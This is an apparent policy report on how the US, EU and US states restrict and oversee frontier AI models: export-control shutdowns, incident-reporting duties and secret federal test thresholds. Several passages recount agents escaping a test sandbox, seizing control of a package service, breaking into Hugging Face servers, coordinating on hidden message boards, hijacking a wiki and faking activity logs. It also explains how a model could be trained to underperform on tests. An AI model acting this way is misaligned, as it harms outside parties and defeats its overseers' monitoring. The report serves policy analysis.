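Two cases are weak evidence of a system. They happened within a month of each other, involved the two leading developers, and came before the administration finished its voluntary framework in August. Officials improvising in June could have adopted a milder approach by autumn.

On 30 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which relies on internal controls and independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took this to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the voluntary approach but found that it left questions unanswered. The Commerce Department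 can still send another letter despite the commitment.

However, Axios's source said of the request to OpenAI, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber." This suggests that such requests are a regular practice, at least for models with strong hacking abilities. If a developer released a comparable closed model without consulting anyone and officials did nothing, that would seriously weaken the claim that a general licensing system exists.

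#### Whether "licensing" is the right word

An ordinary licensing system publishes its requirements, so applicants can find out how to qualify. According to the Foundation for American Innovation post, nobody knows the requirements in this case, and the administration doesn't seem to know them either. In that respect, the events of June were worse for developers than licensing. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the approach a "shadow AI policy" made up of case-by-case interventions.

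The two cases show that officials can take an American company's closed model off the market within hours, using an untested reading of export law. Developers now have to plan for that, so the legal limits on such action are important. But this is a narrower conclusion than the think tanks draw, and it falls short of a rule that every frontier model needs approval.

### The case for acting quickly

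Anthropic itself described Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Writing a public rule could take months, while an attacker needs only hours. A developer can also switch a closed model back on after a mistaken shutdown, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

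This is a better justification for the first response than for keeping the controls in place for nineteen days. After the weekend, officials could have asked CAISI to repeat Anthropic's comparison with weaker models and published the result, or limited the controls to the countries that worried them. The controls also prevented defenders, such as a hospital's security staff, from using Fable to look for flaws during those weeks, while attackers could still use the other models that found the same flaws.

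The government chose a milder option for GPT-5.6, a preview that gave selected defenders a head start while CAISI finished testing and took nothing away from existing customers. OpenAI still objected that the arrangement kept its best tools from other defenders.

### What a lawful restriction would need

Anthropic doesn't dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. On the day of the shutdown, it called for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. These proposals imply at least four requirements, and the June letter fell short on most of them.

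The power should come from a statute that clearly covers AI models and remote access to them. Without one, each new letter is open to the same dispute about whether using a chatbot from Canada is an export.

A restriction should also expire unless officials renew it. Mayer Brown's account of the June letter mentions no end date. A 14-day limit would have forced a decision on 26 June, when Anthropic was still working with the government on the Amazon report. Officials could then have renewed the restriction on Fable, but they would have had to defend it with the evidence gathered over those two weeks.

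Written reasons would have to go beyond naming a foreign threat. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Just Security recommends public guidance on the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it and how likely other models are to pose the same threat. The last item matters most for equal treatment, because if eight other models can do the same thing, officials should have to explain why they restricted only one company. Some details would have to stay secret until the developer had fixed the flaw, but the developer could usually see them.

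An appeal has to be quick to be useful. Legion's lawsuit ended before a judge could rule, and the same will happen to most challenges if restrictions last only a few weeks. A new law could require a hearing within days. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary federal statute on judicial review, so a challenger has to make a harder argument, such as that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

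Mayer Brown suggests a narrower approach that needs no new statute. The Commerce Department could publish a control in an existing category for newly identified technologies, specifying the technical parameters that concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models need an export licence, but the doubts about remote access would remain.

### Restriction in the European Union

The EU has no preclearance for general-purpose models. Northfield must notify the European Commission about Heron but may release the model without waiting for an answer. If something goes wrong, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

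Officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and if the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. Anthropic's negotiations with the US government in June followed a similar course, but without a published procedure.

If the Commission had proposed on 12 June to restrict Fable, Anthropic would normally have had ten working days, until 26 June, to reply, and the model would have stayed available in the meantime. But an exception for urgent cases lets officials act first and hear the company afterwards. The Commission would surely have considered using it, so a European shutdown might have started almost as fast as the American one. Anthropic could then have asked the EU courts to suspend the decision while they considered its case.

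The published power is still broad. The Commission may require mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, but the clause on restriction and recall omits that condition and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The protection this gives a developer will depend on the first disputed case and on how much the Commission already knows about the model from the developer's reports.

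## What developers must report, and to whom

Most of what a regulator knows about a frontier model comes from its developer. California makes large developers publish much of this information. In the EU, developers send more detailed documents to the AI Office, and the public sees a summary at most. New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach from 1 January 2027, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. US federal law requires none of these disclosures.

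California's rules come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The EU's AI Act states its duties in general terms, so most of the European details below come from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the Code, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may use other suitable methods.

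| Information | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| That a covered model exists | Public, by release | AI Office, within two weeks of meeting the condition |
| Safety framework | Public; material changes within 30 days | AI Office, within five business days of approval |
| Risk assessments and test results | Public summary, by release | Model Report to the AI Office, by release |
| Security measures | Public description in the framework | AI Office, in the framework and Model Report |
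| Use inside the company | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months | No regular report on models that stay in-house |
| Serious incidents | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

### Safety frameworks and test results

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and its use of outside assessors, among other topics. The developer must review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any material change.

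The company chooses the thresholds. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these documents. But a company that breaks its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that never publishes a framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. A promise to test for hacking ability "where appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to allow 50 attempts at each of 200 tasks.

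Developers must publish a transparency report on a new model by its release date, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. Many companies already publish a "system card", a technical document about a new model, which satisfies the rule if it contains the required information.

A summary can omit details that affect a test's result, such as the number of attempts the model was given. In the earlier hacking test, the same model fell below the threshold with 10 attempts and far exceeded it with 50. SB 53 doesn't specifically require developers to publish this number. It does prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an attorney general could challenge a developer that reported a low score without disclosing that the test was weak, unless the developer had acted reasonably and in good faith.

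Companies that sign the EU Code must also define tiers of risk in their frameworks, explain which risks they consider acceptable, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. SB 53 does not require such a forecast. A regulator could use one to hire biologists, for example, before the first model that requires their expertise arrives.

The Model Report describes the risk assessment and safeguards for a particular model. It is due by release, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore not start reading the report until the day the model is released. On request, the Office can also get a description of the model's architecture and detailed accounts of the evaluations, which signatories must keep for at least ten years after release.

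The public gets summaries of the framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. California's rules may therefore give the public more information about a model than Europe's do, although European officials see far more than Californian officials.

### Security measures and in-house use

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights. They may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require them to show the full text to anyone. The EU's AI Office receives unredacted documents, except where national security laws prevent this.

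California is ahead of the EU on models that companies use only in-house, because large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use. Developers can submit these summaries confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

The word "any" leaves a gap, because a company that does no assessments has none to summarise. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that a reporting duty triggered by risk assessments gives companies an incentive to skip them, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for the assessments. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring a company to explain in its framework how it assesses in-house risks, and then to follow that framework.

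The federal government briefly collected information of this kind. Executive Order 14110 required developers of models above the compute threshold to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial support for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order. The reports went to the government, not the public, and the order didn't separately require model developers to report incidents.

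### Incident reports

SB 53 requires any frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
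- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

If a spy copied all of Osprey's weights and nobody got hurt, Northfield would not have to report the theft under the first item. This is strange, because the law also requires large developers to explain how they protect their models' weights.

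New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027. Arnold and Llerena report that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so New York will receive reports of the same small set of events, but sooner.

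The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

| Result of the incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
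| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A developer must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. One reason for giving a breach a shorter deadline than a death is that a breach can spread to other victims while officials wait for the report.

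The list may also cover fewer cybersecurity breaches than it appears to. The Code gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act, as quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms. These are the harms in the table, except for the cybersecurity breach. A developer could therefore argue that a breach counts only if it also causes one of the other harms, such as serious harm to property. The draft guidance doesn't settle this because, as Freshfields notes, it covers only "high-risk" AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty.

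### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

- **8 May:** During a training run, an agent tries and fails to reach the internet through Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages to OpenAI's isolated test machines.
- **26 May:** Agents have now reached the internet this way. Around the same time, an internal team observes disallowed internet access.
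- **27 June:** A security tool flags suspicious scanning. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue.
- **5 July:** Responders discover that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory. They take it offline, and hacking tests resume two days later.
- **11–13 July:** Using new flaws, agents break into Hugging Face. They run code on 41 production servers and download four private code repositories.
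- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the breach.
- **20 July:** After a fresh alert the day before, OpenAI links its agents to the attack.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

The agents were looking for material that would help them pass ExploitGym. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public two days before the intrusion but which was running here with reduced safeguards. The other model did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) first called it a "pre-release" model, then corrected this a week later, saying it was a research prototype never meant for release.

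The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. According to Mission Local, around 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had set up inside Artifactory, and 700 joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. The public account of what staff knew in May therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

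#### The state laws

California said OpenAI had no duty to report the hack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the law's item on deception could have required a report.

The exclusion in California's AI law covers only tests "designed to elicit" the deceptive behaviour. Arnold and Llerena point out that ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, was designed to measure hacking on a specific task, not to see whether a model would deceive OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

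In July, they couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's late August report found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That makes deception easier to argue than it was at the hearing. The hardest part to prove is still that the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Thousands of coordinated hacking steps against a real company look like some evidence of this, but a lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test.

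If SB 53 did apply, OpenAI had until 4 August to report the incident, counting from 20 July. The state would have learned very little from the report, because the form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved in-house use. New York's law would have set a deadline of 23 July had it been in force, but the definition would have raised the same doubts.

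State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. It might have, because its definition included a model acting autonomously without a user's request. But this counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so lawyers could have had much the same argument.

#### The EU

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under EU law but that future breaches may not be. They note that OpenAI informed the AI Office. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches would have expired on 25 July.

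GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement makes it much easier to argue that OpenAI had a duty to report. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act didn't cover it, because it was a research model that nobody had placed on the market. California's SB 53 does cover unreleased models above the compute threshold, but its definition of an incident leaves out most of what such a model might do.

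OpenAI could also have disputed whether Hugging Face suffered "serious" harm to its property, and whether the Act covers an attack between two companies' servers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were contesting the Act's scope while the AI Office investigated OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks. Even a clear violation in July would have been hard to punish at the time, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August.

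#### The federal government

According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. The company did this voluntarily, as no federal law required a report.

The White House finished its voluntary framework two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but Axios found that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. Although companies had commented on a draft, the White House didn't let them photograph the final text, so they have to rely partly on memory. California's SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard, but the framework apparently doesn't offer one.

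#### Whether an earlier report would have helped

OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, sooner than any of these deadlines required. The laws would not have sped up its disclosure, though they might have added detail. A duty to report the earlier warning signs could have done more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to those signs.

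If a law had required developers to report within 72 hours any agent that broke out of its test environment or took control of company systems, the alert of 27 June might have led to a report by 30 June, eleven days before the intrusion. Under California's 15-day limit, the deadline would have been 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face. The whole sequence could have fallen between two of California's quarterly summaries, since the public disclosure came only 74 days after the first failed attempt on 8 May.

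A regulator might not have reacted within eleven days, but someone senior at OpenAI would probably have had to approve the report. OpenAI admits that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' message board. A legal deadline for reporting is a fairly reliable way to get such leaders to look at an incident.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine incident reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers near misses alongside actual harm. Under the EU Code, near misses can oblige a developer to reassess its framework, and data on them belongs in a serious incident report, but they don't require a report of their own.

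### What developers disclose in practice

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki to pass messages to one another. The public learned of it only in September. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* added that a Commission spokesperson wouldn't give the report's date, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay or only after journalists found out. Constantin (2026) argued in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code's deadlines don't fit this kind of event.

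OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office about another incident, known as "RubyGems", but filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv also found the law unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Commission has published a reporting template, described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but it is of limited use to companies that don't know whether they have to report.

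Several studies have measured disclosure more broadly, mostly before these laws took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering areas such as training data, compute and the effects of a model after release. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall reflects new indicators and newly included companies, so it doesn't prove that any given company became more secretive. The lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, each scored 14. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose most of this information and stay in business.

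*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public conduct against eight promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that scored zero has poor security or good security it doesn't disclose, which is a decent argument for giving security details to a regulator in confidence.

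Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, compared a draft of the Code with companies' own policies and model documents. For most of the safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies, so much of the Code covers practices that some companies already claimed to follow. They didn't test compliance, and a written policy doesn't prove that staff follow it.

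Companies can also abandon voluntary promises. KQED cites a 2026 assessment of nine companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 wouldn't stop a company from doing this, but the company would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

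There is almost no evidence on whether developers are complying with SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Outsiders can easily check the published frameworks, but they can't see the confidential summaries or incident reports. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

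### Objections to disclosure duties

Developers worry that detailed reports on a model's architecture or training could reveal trade secrets to rivals. The usual answer is to limit who receives those details. The EU has developers send them only to the AI Office, under confidentiality rules. California instead lets companies redact what they publish and exempts incident reports from public records requests. The state can share the reports with legislators, but even those copies may have redactions for what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). California could let an official inspect the unredacted text, which developers already have to keep, to check for abuse without giving up the protection.

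The security objection is strongest in the first days after an incident. A public report on the Artifactory flaws before the vendor had fixed them would have helped attackers. But OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July without naming the software, and supplied the technical details later. A law can use the same order, with developers telling the regulator and the vendor first. A regulator's files could leak too, so officials shouldn't collect working exploit code that they don't need.

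The incident form under the present state laws would take an afternoon to complete, so the work of reporting is a weak objection to them. The EU's reports need more work, including a root-cause analysis, but a developer can leave that analysis out of its first report. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar arrangement for US laws, with a simple notice during the emergency and a full account afterwards.

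A duty to report near misses would be more burdensome. Agents routinely misbehave in training, and a company that reported every attempt to cheat would make the few that mattered hard to find. The duty would need a narrow trigger, such as an agent gaining access to a system its developer had meant to keep it out of.

Some critics expect developers' reports to go unread, although California's Office of Emergency Services must at least review the incident reports it receives. The office mainly handles disasters, and Arnold and Llerena argue that information is worth little if it stays in a state office with limited authority. They want states to share it with federal agencies and others who have the expertise to act on it. Bommasani and colleagues add that existing regulators could often deal with problems found through incident reports without new AI-specific powers.

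Publishing an account of an incident lets more people examine it. After OpenAI's first statement, outside researchers quickly asked how strong the test environment had been, what instructions the agents had received, and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI's technical report answered many of these questions a few weeks later. California's confidential reports won't get this scrutiny. From 1 January 2027 the state must produce an annual anonymised summary that combines them, but the first will be empty if no incident has met the threshold by then.

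## Secret thresholds and unpublished test results

California keeps companies' incident reports confidential. Federal officials also keep much of their own work secret, including how they decide which models to oversee. They can withhold the tasks used to test a model, the threshold for oversight, their decision about a particular model, and the test results.

Suppose the NSA gives Northfield's Osprey model 200 hacking tasks and designates any model that solves at least 100 as a covered frontier model. Osprey solves 120 and does best against hospital networks. The NSA could publish the threshold without revealing the tasks, or announce Osprey's designation without disclosing that it did best against hospitals.

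| | Main reason for secrecy | Main cost of secrecy | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Developers could train on them | Outsiders can't check the test's quality | Classified |
| Threshold | Developers could aim just below it | Developers can't predict the outcome | Reportedly classified |
| Decision | It may expose an unreleased product | Nobody can compare how officials treat similar models | No duty to publish |
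| Findings | Attackers could use them | Errors go unnoticed | CAISI has stopped publishing |

### What US officials have withheld

Executive Order 14409 calls for a "classified benchmarking process", so the test items are clearly classified. Axios reported that the threshold is classified too, though the order's wording arguably allows the government to publish it. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessments and may never learn the results.

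The order doesn't classify the voluntary framework, which sets the terms for early access. Officials still decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. A White House official told Axios that the unclassified status of such documents "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended a review meeting on 4 August. As the previous section noted, officials didn't let companies photograph the text.

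#### The halt at CAISI

Until June 2026, CAISI published reports on what leading models could do. About a week after the president signed the order, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing them. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible.

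The halt goes further than the order, which classifies only the new tests of hacking ability and doesn't require CAISI to stop publishing.

On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about the reports (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In November, ABC News reported that the centre was still not publishing its research. However, Scale AI released its chemistry benchmark through a partnership with the centre in October, so the halt seems to apply more to findings about particular models than to the centre's work on tests.

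#### The freedom-of-information case

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, asked four government bodies on 7 August for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it. It sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that the order classifies only the benchmarking and that the framework appeared to be unclassified because officials had shown it to private companies.

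The government released 132 pages in mid-September. The AI critic Gary Marcus said they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The two sides also reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

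Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October and the index that came with it. The government withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total:

- the seven-page framework, dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority
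- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, identifying the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The messages begin on 25 June, more than a month before officials finished the framework. That date supports the accounts that officials cleared OpenAI's customers for the GPT-5.6 preview, which started on 26 June, although the index doesn't name the model.

Some of the government's legal grounds look stronger than others. It withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which protects only properly classified records. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone has since classified all or part of the framework. The government also relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, so it is an awkward basis for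 withholding rules that the government wrote. The exemption for confidential business information fits the 28 messages better, because the government took the partners' names from customer lists that it treats as confidential.

Judges often defer to agencies on national security. In April 2026 one judge let the Commerce Department withhold proposals to add foreign companies to its export-restrictions list, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). But in September 2025 another judge in the same district criticised an intelligence office for offering "little more than boilerplate language" to justify its secrecy, according to a Justice Department case summary. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the framework by early November, and there appears to have been none by early December.

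### The arguments for secrecy

#### Developers can train on published tests

Leaked test items can inflate a model's score, which is a strong argument for hiding them. Suppose 40 of the NSA's 200 tasks leak with their solutions. A weaker model that solves 90 of the 200 tasks would solve about 18 of those 40 without the leak. If the leaked solutions enter its training data, it may solve all 40. Its score would then rise to 112, which is over the threshold, though the model would be no better at hacking real networks.

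Northfield could also use the leak to cheat. Osprey solves 120 tasks, including about 24 of the leaked ones. If Northfield trained Osprey to fail those 24, its score would drop to about 96 and it would escape designation.

Another reason for hiding the items, Merve Hickok writes in Tech Policy Press, is that adversaries could study them to learn which exploits the government can and can't detect.

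Neither reason applies to the threshold of 100. A developer that knows the threshold but not the tasks can't train a model on the answers. It could train a model to underperform whenever the model seems to be under test, but the developer could do that without knowing the threshold.

#### Published findings help attackers

How much published test results help attackers depends on how detailed the findings are. Attackers learn little from the news that Osprey solved 120 tasks, because they can try the model themselves once it is on sale. Developers often advertise such abilities anyway, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

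A working method for bypassing Osprey's safeguards or a list of unfixed software flaws would help attackers immediately. Testers can usually publish those details after the developer or software vendor has fixed the problem.

The finding about hospitals is harder to handle because publishing it might direct criminals towards hospitals, but the hospitals' own security staff need the same warning. Testers could tell the staff privately first and publish after a few weeks. This works less well if Osprey is open-weight, because Northfield can't fix the copies people have already downloaded, and some hospitals take years to replace old equipment.

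#### Developers can design around a known threshold

Some ways of staying below a threshold are what a government should want, such as Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from its training data. Publishing the threshold would give other companies a target for similar work, because they would know how much hacking ability they had to remove.

The worry is that a developer could submit a model that scores 95, get it cleared, and add more hacking ability a month later. Secrecy does little to prevent this, and officials would do better to retest models after major changes.

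A secret threshold is also hard to keep from companies that use the system often. Northfield could ask officials about three unfinished versions of Osprey, compare the answers with the results of its own hacking tests, and estimate where the threshold lies. A company with one model would learn much less, so the largest developers would gain an advantage.

Secrecy makes more sense if the threshold describes real defences than if it is a score on a secret test, which reveals almost nothing. A foreign intelligence service could learn what worries American defenders from a threshold such as "can break into a network protected by this product".

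#### Announcements can expose unreleased models

Naming Osprey as a covered model before its release could reveal Northfield's plans to competitors and help spies identify whose weights to steal. These are good reasons to wait, but they largely disappear once Osprey is on sale. Announcing the designation then would let customers and rival developers see whether officials had treated similar models alike.

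### The arguments against secrecy

Secrecy makes planning difficult. The review is voluntary, so Northfield won't break the law by guessing wrong about Osprey's status. But it may have to choose between postponing an announced launch and refusing a government request. Asking early would help only if officials answered in time.

Customers and investors have the same problem, but they can't ask. Protect Democracy argued that businesses were making irreversible commitments under rules they couldn't see. It also said that California legislators were voting on AI standards without seeing the federal framework. Those legislators also can't judge whether a hidden document contains a federal standard that SB 53 would accept as equivalent.

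Outsiders can't correct findings they haven't seen. Anthropic could respond to the Fable shutdown by running the same tasks on weaker public models. But if the NSA reported only that Osprey had failed a classified test, nobody outside government could tell whether older models would fail it too.

#### Advantages for insiders

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter first reported by Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, summarises the coalition's complaint that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says.

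Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, so they had advance notice and some influence. Accounts differ on how far officials shut out smaller companies. Stan reports that they were largely excluded, while Forlini's sources said that a variety of them attended the August meeting. Many small developers are far from the frontier, and the framework reportedly wouldn't cover them. The disadvantage is greater for a company that hopes to train its first frontier model next year, or for a security firm that wants to become a trusted partner and doesn't know how to qualify.

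#### Congress and allies

Tech Policy Press notes that the order requires no unclassified summaries for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Legislators with the right clearances could still ask for a classified briefing, but the order doesn't require officials to offer one, and legislators couldn't discuss its details in public debate.

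Allies may also hesitate to rely on a US review whose standards they can't see. Hickok expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. Britain is better placed than most to judge the results because it has its own testing institute and close intelligence ties with the United States. A government with neither would have to accept the American result without evidence or pay for its own tests.

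### Five questions and the export-control comparison

De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay secret, and proposes judging the US system by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions. Little public information is available to answer them.

| Question | What outsiders know in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Hacking ability above a classified threshold, and reportedly other conditions |
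| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access; no stated consequence |
| Who gets early access, and by what criteria? | Roughly 100 organisations had access by August; no published criteria |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | No appeal under the order |
| What will officials tell the public, and when? | No required reports |

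On the second question, De Mooy recommends a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model. To restrict release for longer, officials would have to cite a legal power and give their reasons. This would protect Northfield from an endless review, but it would also put pressure on testers who discovered something alarming just before the deadline.

De Mooy answers the first question mainly by using export control as a precedent. For decades, the US government published technical thresholds for controlled goods, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An exporter could check its product against the published threshold without knowing how officials had chosen the threshold.

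The comparison shows that a public threshold can work with secret methods. However, a chip company can measure its chip's speed with ordinary equipment, while Northfield can't measure Osprey's score on a secret test. Knowing that the threshold is 100 tasks would therefore help Northfield only if it also had similar tasks to practise on.

Companies have also designed products to avoid public export thresholds. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2022, Nvidia made versions for China that stayed within the published limits. Officials saw this and tightened the limits a year later, but Chinese customers had time to buy the chips before then.

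Export controls are not always public either. The letter that shut down Fable was a private notice under export law. In April, a judge ruled that the Commerce Department could withhold the proposals behind a public list of restricted companies. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the government would name the covered models after their release but keep some of the evidence secret.

### What UK AISI publishes

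UK AISI has no power to designate models, so it has no official threshold to hide. It is a more useful comparison for test methods and findings than for thresholds.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presented guidance from an international network of testing bodies, along with the institute's own engineering playbook. The United States belongs to the network. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a project to help others repeat benchmark results. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported on further technical guidance in October.

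The institute has also published findings that embarrassed it. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Testers had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of them an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI published its *Incident Report* on 4 August, with a full technical report.

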